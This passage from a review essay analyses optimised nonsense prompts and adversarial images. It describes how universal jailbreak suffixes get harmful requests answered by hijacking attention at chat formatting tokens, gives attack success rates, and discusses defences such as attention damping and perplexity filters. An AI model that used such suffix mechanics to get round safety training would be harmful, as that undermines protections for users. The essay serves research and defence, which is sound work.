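In the 2025 study that introduced influence scores, Melamed and colleagues examined both the tokens in optimised prompts and the activations they produce. In ordinary text, a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare, in a regular pattern called Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Normalised entropy measures how far a set of prompts departs from such a lopsided pattern:

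$$H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of different tokens and $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the text. The value is 1 if all the tokens are equally common, and lower if a few dominate. For the model trained on children's stories, it was 0.90 for optimised prompts and 0.71 for the plain originals. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 and 0.80. The optimised prompts also used more tokens that were rare in the training data.

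Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned too little about rare tokens, which could make these tokens produce stronger signals during the search. A simpler explanation is that most of a model's vocabulary is rare and the search doesn't reward common tokens, so any position that hardly affects the output will probably end up with a rare one. If Melamed and colleagues are right, tokens with high influence scores should be especially likely to be rare.

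For the probes, Melamed and colleagues took the last token's activations at each layer and ranked each number $j$ in the list, which they call a feature, by how much its average differed between the two kinds of prompt:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}h^{\text{optimised}}_{i,j}$$

Here $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of natural and optimised prompts. They then trained classifiers on only the top-ranked features. They describe the accuracy as high even with very few features, but show it only in graphs and don't state percentages.

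Melamed and colleagues also ran two controls, and the probes' accuracy was close to chance in both. One compared natural prompts with other natural prompts, which shows that the method doesn't find a difference between just any two sets of prompts. The other compared natural prompts with "randomly generated" ones. Its result is puzzling because random tokens differ from English in obvious ways, so a probe should separate them easily. Cherepanova and Zou found that the internal states produced by random tokens clustered apart from those for natural text. Melamed and colleagues don't explain how they generated their random prompts. If they used random tokens, their probes detect something specific to optimised prompts rather than gibberish in general.

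The choice of the last token may also have made the task easier. One plain prompt for Pythia-1.4B ends with a full stop and its optimised counterpart ends with "?).", so a probe could do well on such pairs just by recognising the final token. This wouldn't explain success on chat models if their formatting put the same tokens at the end of both prompts.

### Zeroing the telltale features

Melamed and colleagues next tested whether the features that distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones affected the output. They set the top-ranked features in one layer to zero and checked how the ten most likely next tokens changed. If optimised prompts relied on a separate set of features, zeroing the top-ranked ones should have stopped those prompts from working and disrupted natural prompts much less.

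Zeroing the top-ranked features changed the predictions much more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same for natural and optimised prompts. Melamed and colleagues had expected the optimised prompts to be more sensitive, as they are to changes in their tokens. They mention that changes in the later layers seemed to affect optimised prompts more.

This counts against a separate subspace for optimised prompts, but the test was crude. A feature with large values can easily have a large difference in averages, and removing it may damage any prompt. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, have a few channels with very large values almost regardless of the input, as Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the ranking picked out such channels, we should expect equal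 harm, and random features were not a fair comparison. A more informative test would replace each feature's value in the optimised prompt with its value in the plain twin. If the replies stayed the same, the feature would be a by-product of the strange text.

Melamed and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into next-token predictions and compared the predictions for each pair of twins. In chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. In base models, the predictions differed more from the start.

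The agreement in the final layers was guaranteed, because the study kept only optimised prompts whose replies were fairly close to those of the originals. The early agreement in chat models may also be an artefact, since identical formatting tokens at the end of the prompts would start with identical activations. That leaves the divergence in the middle layers, which fits the probe results but is again only a signal. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, warn that such conversions don't establish causes by themselves. In their experiments, intervening didn't necessarily have the most effect in the parts of a model where a behaviour was easiest to see.

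Melamed and colleagues also found, on many more models, that nonsense prompts produce recognisably different activity, but there is no good evidence for the rest of the "distinct pathway" claim, that models process these prompts using separate parts of the model. However, the two studies used different kinds of prompt. AutoPrompt's prompts only had to produce correct answers, while Melamed and colleagues' prompts imitated plain prompts and often kept some of their wording, so models may well process them more like plain text. The claim could still be true of AutoPrompt's prompts, and nobody seems to have run the zeroing test on those.

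### How nonsense suffixes draw attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) provides better causal evidence about a different kind of optimised text. It studies nonsense suffixes that an attacker adds to a readable harmful request to make the model comply. A suffix is more universal if it works on more requests. Most of the analysis uses the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with parts repeated on small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

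A chat model's input has a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 and blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in every layer. The attacks then consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, including the start of the reply, stopped them only occasionally.

This is partly expected, because the model generates the first token of its reply from the last formatting token, and a suffix can influence that first token only by affecting the activations there. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the opening words of a compliant reply already in place. For most suffixes, blocking the same attention still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, even though the model could attend to the suffix directly while writing the rest of the reply.

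They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure on the same request. Copying the attention step's output at the formatting tokens from the successful run into the failed one made the attack succeed in most pairs. Together, these experiments show that the model uses the information that passes from the suffix to the formatting tokens, at least in Gemma 2. They don't show that only nonsense suffixes work this way. Running the same tests on a plain suffix, such as a request to answer in capitals, would check this.

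What does seem unusual is how strongly the suffixes act there. The attention output $\mathbf{Y}$ at the last formatting token is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it and from the token itself. If $\mathbf{Y}_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle \mathbf{Y}_T,\mathbf{Y}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{Y}\|^2}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written attacks. The request contributed much less. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, but the correlation was moderate even in the layer where it was strongest (0.55), so dominance leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

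Ben-Tov and colleagues used the finding to build a defence that needs no retraining. It reduces some of the contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens, cutting the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their strength. It does this for every prompt, so it doesn't have to recognise attacks. The table shows percentages before and after applying the defence. AlpacaEval measures the quality of replies, and MMLU consists of exam questions.

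| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

Before the defence, attack success rates were nearly identical across the models, presumably because of how the researchers assembled the test prompts, so these rates don't show how vulnerable each model is. With the defence, attack success fell by 36 to 51 percentage points, while ordinary performance fell by 0.6 to 2.2.

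Unlike the zeroing test, this intervention did far more damage to the optimised text than to ordinary use. It noticeably changed the wording of ordinary replies, with an overlap of 0.55 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical, but a reworded answer can be just as good. The greater damage to optimised text suggests that nonsense suffixes use the same attention mechanism as other text but depend more on a few very strong connections. Optimised text may instead break easily under any disturbance. Weakening a random 1% of the contributions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

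The suffixes in this test came from searches against the unprotected models. An attacker who could search with the defence switched on might do better, so the figures don't show how well the defence would work against someone who knew about it.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that shifts in internal activations predict which suffixes will transfer, but that similarity of meaning between prompts is only a weak predictor.

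### Do explanations from ordinary text hold on strange inputs?

When Kervadec and colleagues labelled units using Wikipedia and then used the labels to interpret nonsense prompts, they assumed that a unit does the same job in both settings. Newer interpretability tools depend on similar assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ as a combination of a few features:

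$$\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\approx\mathbf{h}$$

Training sets the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$, and makes the function $\phi$ output zero for most features. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model then names a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The names are therefore based on the text the labellers looked at, which is normally ordinary text.

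*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) tests how stable these features are. It calls sparse autoencoders and similar tools "interpretable replacement networks" because analysts read their explanations from an approximate stand-in for part of the model. For nine replacement networks from five model families, the paper checks whether the 20 most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded.

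When one word was swapped for a listed synonym, the median network kept roughly 16 of the 20 features, averaged over layers, compared with about 11 after a complete paraphrase. These counts are converted from the overlap scores that Ladner and Althoff report. The least stable network, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, kept about 11 after a synonym swap and about 5 after a paraphrase. The drops in overlap of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise come from that network's worst layer.

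Some of this instability comes from the underlying model rather than the replacement networks. The model predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes, so its internal processing must sometimes have changed too. Replacing a word with a listed synonym can also change a sentence's meaning.

To isolate the tool's own error, Ladner and Althoff measured how far the stand-in can drift from the model. They took a set $\mathcal{H}$ that contains the activations for many rewordings and everything in between, and looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

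$$\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{h})\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{h}\in\mathcal{H}$$

This means no number in the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on $\delta$, and a formal verification program gives a guaranteed upper bound. On GPT-2 both bounds rose in the later layers, so the growing error there isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

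Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with this test in mind cut the guaranteed upper bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place, which Ladner and Althoff attribute partly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. So far, the method can verify only one layer at a time, not a whole language model.

This evidence is indirect, because none of the inputs was an optimised nonsense prompt. But if swapping one word can change a quarter or more of the main features, we can't assume that an explanation made on ordinary text still applies to a string like "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", which is much further from ordinary text than a paraphrase is.

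Researchers could test this directly, and with little compute, by running existing sparse autoencoders on optimised prompts, random tokens and plain text, then comparing the reconstruction errors. A large error on optimised prompts would mean that the features describe those activations badly. A small error would be encouraging, but wouldn't show that the features' names are still accurate for these prompts. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts sparse autoencoders into a model as a defence against optimised suffixes, but doesn't use them to explain the suffixes.

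### Putting activations into words

Some recent tools describe activations in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training uses about a million constructed examples, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026). The examples include questions about a model's hidden instructions and tasks that involve predicting the tokens near a given activation.

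A natural language autoencoder has two parts. One writes a short description of an activation $\mathbf{h}$, and the other reconstructs the activation as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ from that description alone. Training reduces the error $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$, which rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation.

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million such descriptions on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some described activations from prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text a model has to process. In one collection, descriptions of activations inside the injected text mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of activations elsewhere.

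They also tried the tools on copies of the models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, and at 12% to 25% of positions where the text was identical for every secret word, so the tools can't have relied on the text alone. This shows that the descriptions can stay informative when a model has changed since the tools were trained, but not that they do so when the input is nonsense.

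A brief literature search found no study that had tried either kind of tool on optimised nonsense prompts. Prompts without obvious keywords would be a more revealing test than the star-formation prompt, which is too easy because a tool could name its topic from the word "stars" alone.

Even an accurate description of an activation might include information that the model doesn't use. Researchers could test for this with a natural language autoencoder by changing the topic in the description, converting the edited description back into an activation and inserting it into the model. If the reply changed to the new topic, but didn't when they inserted an activation made from the unedited description, that would be evidence that the model uses the information described.

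## Evidence from images: how many strange inputs a classifier accepts, and when people can read them

Researchers can test more directly with images than with text whether a strange input carries real information. They can alter every pixel slightly, leave the picture looking the same to a person, and train a new classifier on the altered pictures to find out what the alterations contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

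They altered each photograph just enough for an ordinary classifier to assign it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The table shows the percentage it got right, and the results for a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

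| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels that follow a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the alterations were almost the only thing in the images from which the new classifier could have learned what a cat is. The fixed rule is a harder test because, if every dog is labelled "cat", a classifier can learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and then get real dogs and cats wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the real photographs right, so it had learned from the alterations even though the visible shapes were matched with the wrong labels.

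To explain this, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

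A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such features whether or not people can see them, and an attacker can then change them without changing what a person sees. This would also explain why attacks transfer between separately trained classifiers, which would pick up many of the same features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the images with fixed-rule labels, the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

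If they are right, an explanation of a classifier that mentions only ears and tails leaves out part of what the classifier uses. They conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on non-robust features.

### Patterns in the data, or faults in one network?

Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might contain a little of what people can see. He measured this leakage in the images with random labels and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, where a model that learned from the visible content would mostly get the wrong answer.

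Preetum Nakkiran's objection limits the theory more. He constructed adversarial images that don't transfer to other networks, and found that a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. So some adversarial images must exploit something other than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of the problem.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call the other kind "adversarial bugs" and try to measure how common they are. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average their outputs, written $\tilde f$. They then compare the averaged output for the original image with that for the altered one:

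$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}}),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{altered}})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here $JS$ is a standard distance between two sets of class probabilities, and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration changes the copies' output about as much as swapping a real dog for a real cat would, while a score near 0 means it fools only the network under attack.

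The two kinds of image also respond differently to harmless edits. Crawford and colleagues applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes used in the network's training. Images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images they had made hard to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

When the permitted change was small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks were bugs. Larger changes mostly manipulated features. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacks against itself, protected well against bugs but failed once the attacker could make changes large enough to alter features. The boundary between the two kinds is somewhat artificial, because a genuine pattern that only one copy learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

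Crawford and colleagues also repeated another experiment from the 2019 study, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a fairly robust classifier. In the repeat, when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the classifier's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Filtering the training data this way is evidently no substitute for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, which would explain the gap.

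### Many features in few dimensions

Two recent studies look for the cause in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

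$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Interference is the total amount that other features add to a target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features a little. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target's reading.

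Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet18, so they tested only how robustness affected it. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but the activations of robust networks might vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

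Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks. In a simple linear network, the most effective small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\boldsymbol\delta\propto\mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

where the matrix $\mathbf{W}_e$ compresses the input and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Transfer between toy networks ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on how similarly they had arranged their features.

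The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers and checked whether its geometry predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary test images correctly, against 89.3% for the wider one, so the theory worked best on a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong regularisation, which pushes a network towards simpler internal representations, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it causes all vulnerability.

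This account can still fit the mislabelled-images experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on real images, so a new classifier can learn something from them.

### How many images count as a cat

All of these studies begin with a photograph and change it slightly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead consider everything a classifier would accept as a member of a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. For an image with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

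$$PM=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $D=3{,}072$.

To get each sample from the set, they start from a new image of random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They adjust the image in the direction that most increases the log probability of the class, move any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeat until the probability exceeds $p_0$.

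They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio asks how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction, it equals

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give a score of 2, whereas variances of 9 and 1 give $100/82$, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

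The other measure uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ follows the distribution

$$P(\text{ratio}\le\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$$

so the observed ratios give an estimate of $d$. Half of them should be below 1.035 in 20 dimensions, and below 1.0014 in 500. An accurate estimate in high dimensions needs an impossibly large number of samples, and with too few the method gives a figure that is too low.

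A standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. For this network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the neighbour estimate at least 500, compared with about 10 and 20 respectively for natural images of a single class. On ImageNet, a standard network's manifolds had over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural images had about 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" between people and machines.

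CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave a similar result even for a meaningless caption. The set of images it matched strongly to "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had as high a dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise. A strong match required a score of 0.6, but real photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple captions, so these sets leave out most real photographs.

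### When the samples become recognisable

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, but even the most robust network's manifold had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150, many times the figures for natural images. They found the same trend among ImageNet networks.

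The main paper also shows individual samples for four networks. Only the two most robust of the four produced recognisable pictures, and only in their lowest-dimensional classes.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | none | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.2% | none | 1,397 to 3,016 across classes |
| 60.0% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
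| 71.1% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

For a few classes, the search produced pictures that looked like an animal, although it started from noise, maximised the network's confidence and was not designed to make realistic pictures. This is encouraging for anyone who wants strange inputs to be readable. However, Salvatore and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, knowing which class each was supposed to show, and report no test in which people had to name the class without a label.

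Other measurements suggest the similarity to natural images is limited. The main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those in natural images only slightly better than chance. Natural images also have much more coarse structure than fine detail, and the robust networks' samples moved towards this pattern but did not reach it.

### What the dimension figures measure

Strictly speaking, every network's manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a classifier's confidence changes smoothly. If it is above 90% for an image, it will stay above 90% after a small enough change to any pixel. The figures are better understood as measures of how widely the samples spread.

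That spread depends partly on the starting noise. With a million samples, the number Salvatore and colleagues used to check their CIFAR-10 estimates, unaltered random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A standard network's figure is about 3,060, almost what one would expect if the search had barely changed the noise. The finding still matters, because a network that confidently classifies barely altered noise as a cat does accept an enormous range of images.

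The comparison between networks is harder to interpret. If the search began from photographs, a fragile network would accept them after nearly invisible changes, so the samples' participation ratio should be about as low as the photographs'. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are usually only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often above 95%. The search therefore has to push an image further beyond a robust network's usual inputs, and this alone might lower the measured dimension. Repeating the comparison with a threshold set at each network's usual confidence would help check this.

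The natural-image figure of 10 to 20 is also a poor estimate of what people would accept. It comes from photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or in a photograph with faint speckles, so the set of images they would call cats is much larger than the set of cat photographs. It is probably still much smaller than the set a standard network would call cats, because people don't see cats in random noise.

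### Working the distance formula

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a high-dimensional manifold would make a network fragile. They replace the manifold with an ellipsoid that has $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional space, and place its centre at random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,\qquad R_{\text{eff}}=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d r_i^2}$$

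The first term is the distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no width. The second is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii $r_i$, which are drawn evenly from 6 to 30.

For a 20-dimensional manifold, the first term is $(3{,}072-20)/6$, or about 509. The second term is zero, because $\sqrt{20/6}$ is about 1.8 and every radius is at least 6. The expected squared distance between two random images is $3{,}072/6=512$, so a 20-dimensional manifold is hardly any closer to a random image than another random image is.

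At full dimension the first term disappears. The effective radius is about 19.3 and $\sqrt{3{,}072/6}$ is about 22.6, so the formula gives $(22.6-19.3)^2$, or about 11. The paper gives about 50. The difference seems to arise because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere with radius $R_{\text{eff}}$. A random image is most likely to lie outside the ellipsoid in its narrow directions, which a sphere doesn't have. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself, with the same radii, gives about 52. The formula therefore underestimates the distance to the manifold, but the large drop from 509 is real in this model.

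Even so, a squared distance of 50 is too far for a standard attack, which changes each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 and so moves the image by a squared distance of at most about 3. The model shows why higher dimension brings a manifold closer, but it doesn't by itself predict that attacks of the usual size will succeed.

### Correlation and cause

On the real networks, the squared distance the search travelled fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest. This fits the theory, but the distance and the dimension come from the same samples, so a search that barely changes the noise will give both a short distance and a high dimension. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances that were strongly correlated with those from noise, so the distances, at least, aren't specific to starting from noise.

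Salvatore and colleagues argue that no network can become robust until its manifolds are as low-dimensional as human concepts. The evidence from the 18 networks is only a correlation. None of the networks had been trained specifically to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and adversarial training may reduce both the dimension and the success of attacks without either causing the other. To test for causation, researchers could reduce the dimension without using adversarial images and check whether robust accuracy improved.

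Lower-dimensional manifolds are unlikely to be enough to make a network robust. If a filter lowered a fragile network's confidence on anything resembling noise, the network's manifolds would shrink enormously. But an attacker could probably still get a photograph of a dog classified as a cat with a tiny change to the image, because the altered photograph would pass the filter.

The extension to language is a conjecture. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences would make a model produce it with high probability. This is plausible given how often short prompts could make Falcon-7b produce arbitrary tokens, but they made no measurements on language models. Token sequences don't form a continuous space, so neither measure of dimension would apply to them without changes.

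### Choosing which mistake a classifier makes

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs more control than one who will accept any mistake. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues measured how hard that control is at different image sizes. They shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with various designs and defences. One set of images showed vegetable seeds, another showed dishes of food, and the third contained pictures from ten AI image generators, where the classifier had to tell the generators apart.

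For each size, they took the most robust network and found how large a change, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value, an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. The table shows how many times larger this mean squared change had to be to get a chosen wrong class than to get any wrong class, averaged over target classes.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
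| Vegetable seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| AI-generated pictures | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

This measure was therefore about two to four times as high when the attacker chose the answer, and up to 6.5 times as high for the hardest target classes. In practice, the attack succeeded for every combination of original and target class tried. That is far more complete control than anyone has shown over a language model's exact sentences.

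As images grew, the ratio between the sizes of the changes needed by the two kinds of attack fell fairly steadily only for pictures of food. For AI-generated pictures, it was higher at the largest image size than at the smallest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that ratios become unreliable when the changes are this small. They emphasise that the absolute difference shrank as images grew, but it did so mainly because both kinds of attack needed smaller changes per pixel.

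Their finding that larger images are easier to attack also depends on the measure. From the smallest size to the largest, the average squared change required per pixel value fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 22 for AI-generated pictures. But the largest images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change rose for all three. An attacker who wants the change to be hard to see will probably prefer the per-pixel measure, but the result doesn't mean that larger images are closer to the wrong class in total distance.

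Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative cost of choosing the target disappears as the number of pixel values $n$ grows. If $\gamma$ is the mean squared change that the theory allows for an untargeted attack, the allowance for a targeted one is

$$\gamma\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^2$$

where $V_0$ is the smallest share of the space of possible images that the classifier assigns to any class. The extra term vanishes if $\gamma$ and $V_0$ stay fixed while $n$ grows. In the experiments, however, $\gamma$ shrank as the images grew, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the ratio to approach 1 at these sizes.

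The proof also assumes that the images of a class don't become too concentrated in a small part of the space as $n$ grows, but the study's measurements suggest that they do. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

### Building readable inputs on purpose

An image generator turns a list of internal numbers into a realistic picture. An attacker who alters those numbers can change whole shapes and textures instead of individual pixels. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched for such alterations that would make an ImageNet classifier give a wrong answer. The resulting changes to the picture are large enough to see, and a person can often describe what they show.

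A description might still be wrong about why the image works, so Casper and colleagues used the images to make predictions and tested them on new inputs. When an adversarial image suggested that a classifier associated some object with the wrong class, they pasted an ordinary photograph of that object into another picture and checked whether the classifier chose that class. Some of the pasted photographs caused the predicted mistakes.

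This is better evidence of understanding than a good explanation in hindsight, because the explanation has to work on an input that the search didn't produce. It is also a form of predictable editing. A successful paste shows that the association exists, but not that it explains everything in the original adversarial image. We also can't tell how often such explanations are right unless researchers count the failed guesses too.

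*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) later automated the search for natural images to paste. It reproduced earlier examples and reported hundreds of other weaknesses that people could easily describe.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested interpretability tools on a classifier with planted faults. Casper and colleagues made particular patterns or objects trigger chosen mistakes, then checked whether various tools could reveal the triggers. Because the researchers knew the triggers in advance, they could count wrong explanations as well as right ones. Tools that highlight the influential parts of an existing image often failed, even on images that contained the trigger.

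## Defence tests: detecting or altering optimised inputs

A defender doesn't have to explain an optimised input to stop it. It may be enough that such inputs have some property that ordinary ones lack. Optimised prompts usually have high perplexity, stop working after small edits and produce recognisable activity inside the model, and researchers have built defences on each of these properties.

### Filtering out improbable text

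Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They attached optimised 20-token suffixes to harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five small chat models. The filter blocked any prompt whose perplexity was higher than that of any of the harmful requests without a suffix. A second version checked blocks of ten tokens separately, so that a long stretch of normal text couldn't hide a short burst of nonsense. Both versions caught every attack, except that 1% of the attacks on one model got past the simpler filter.

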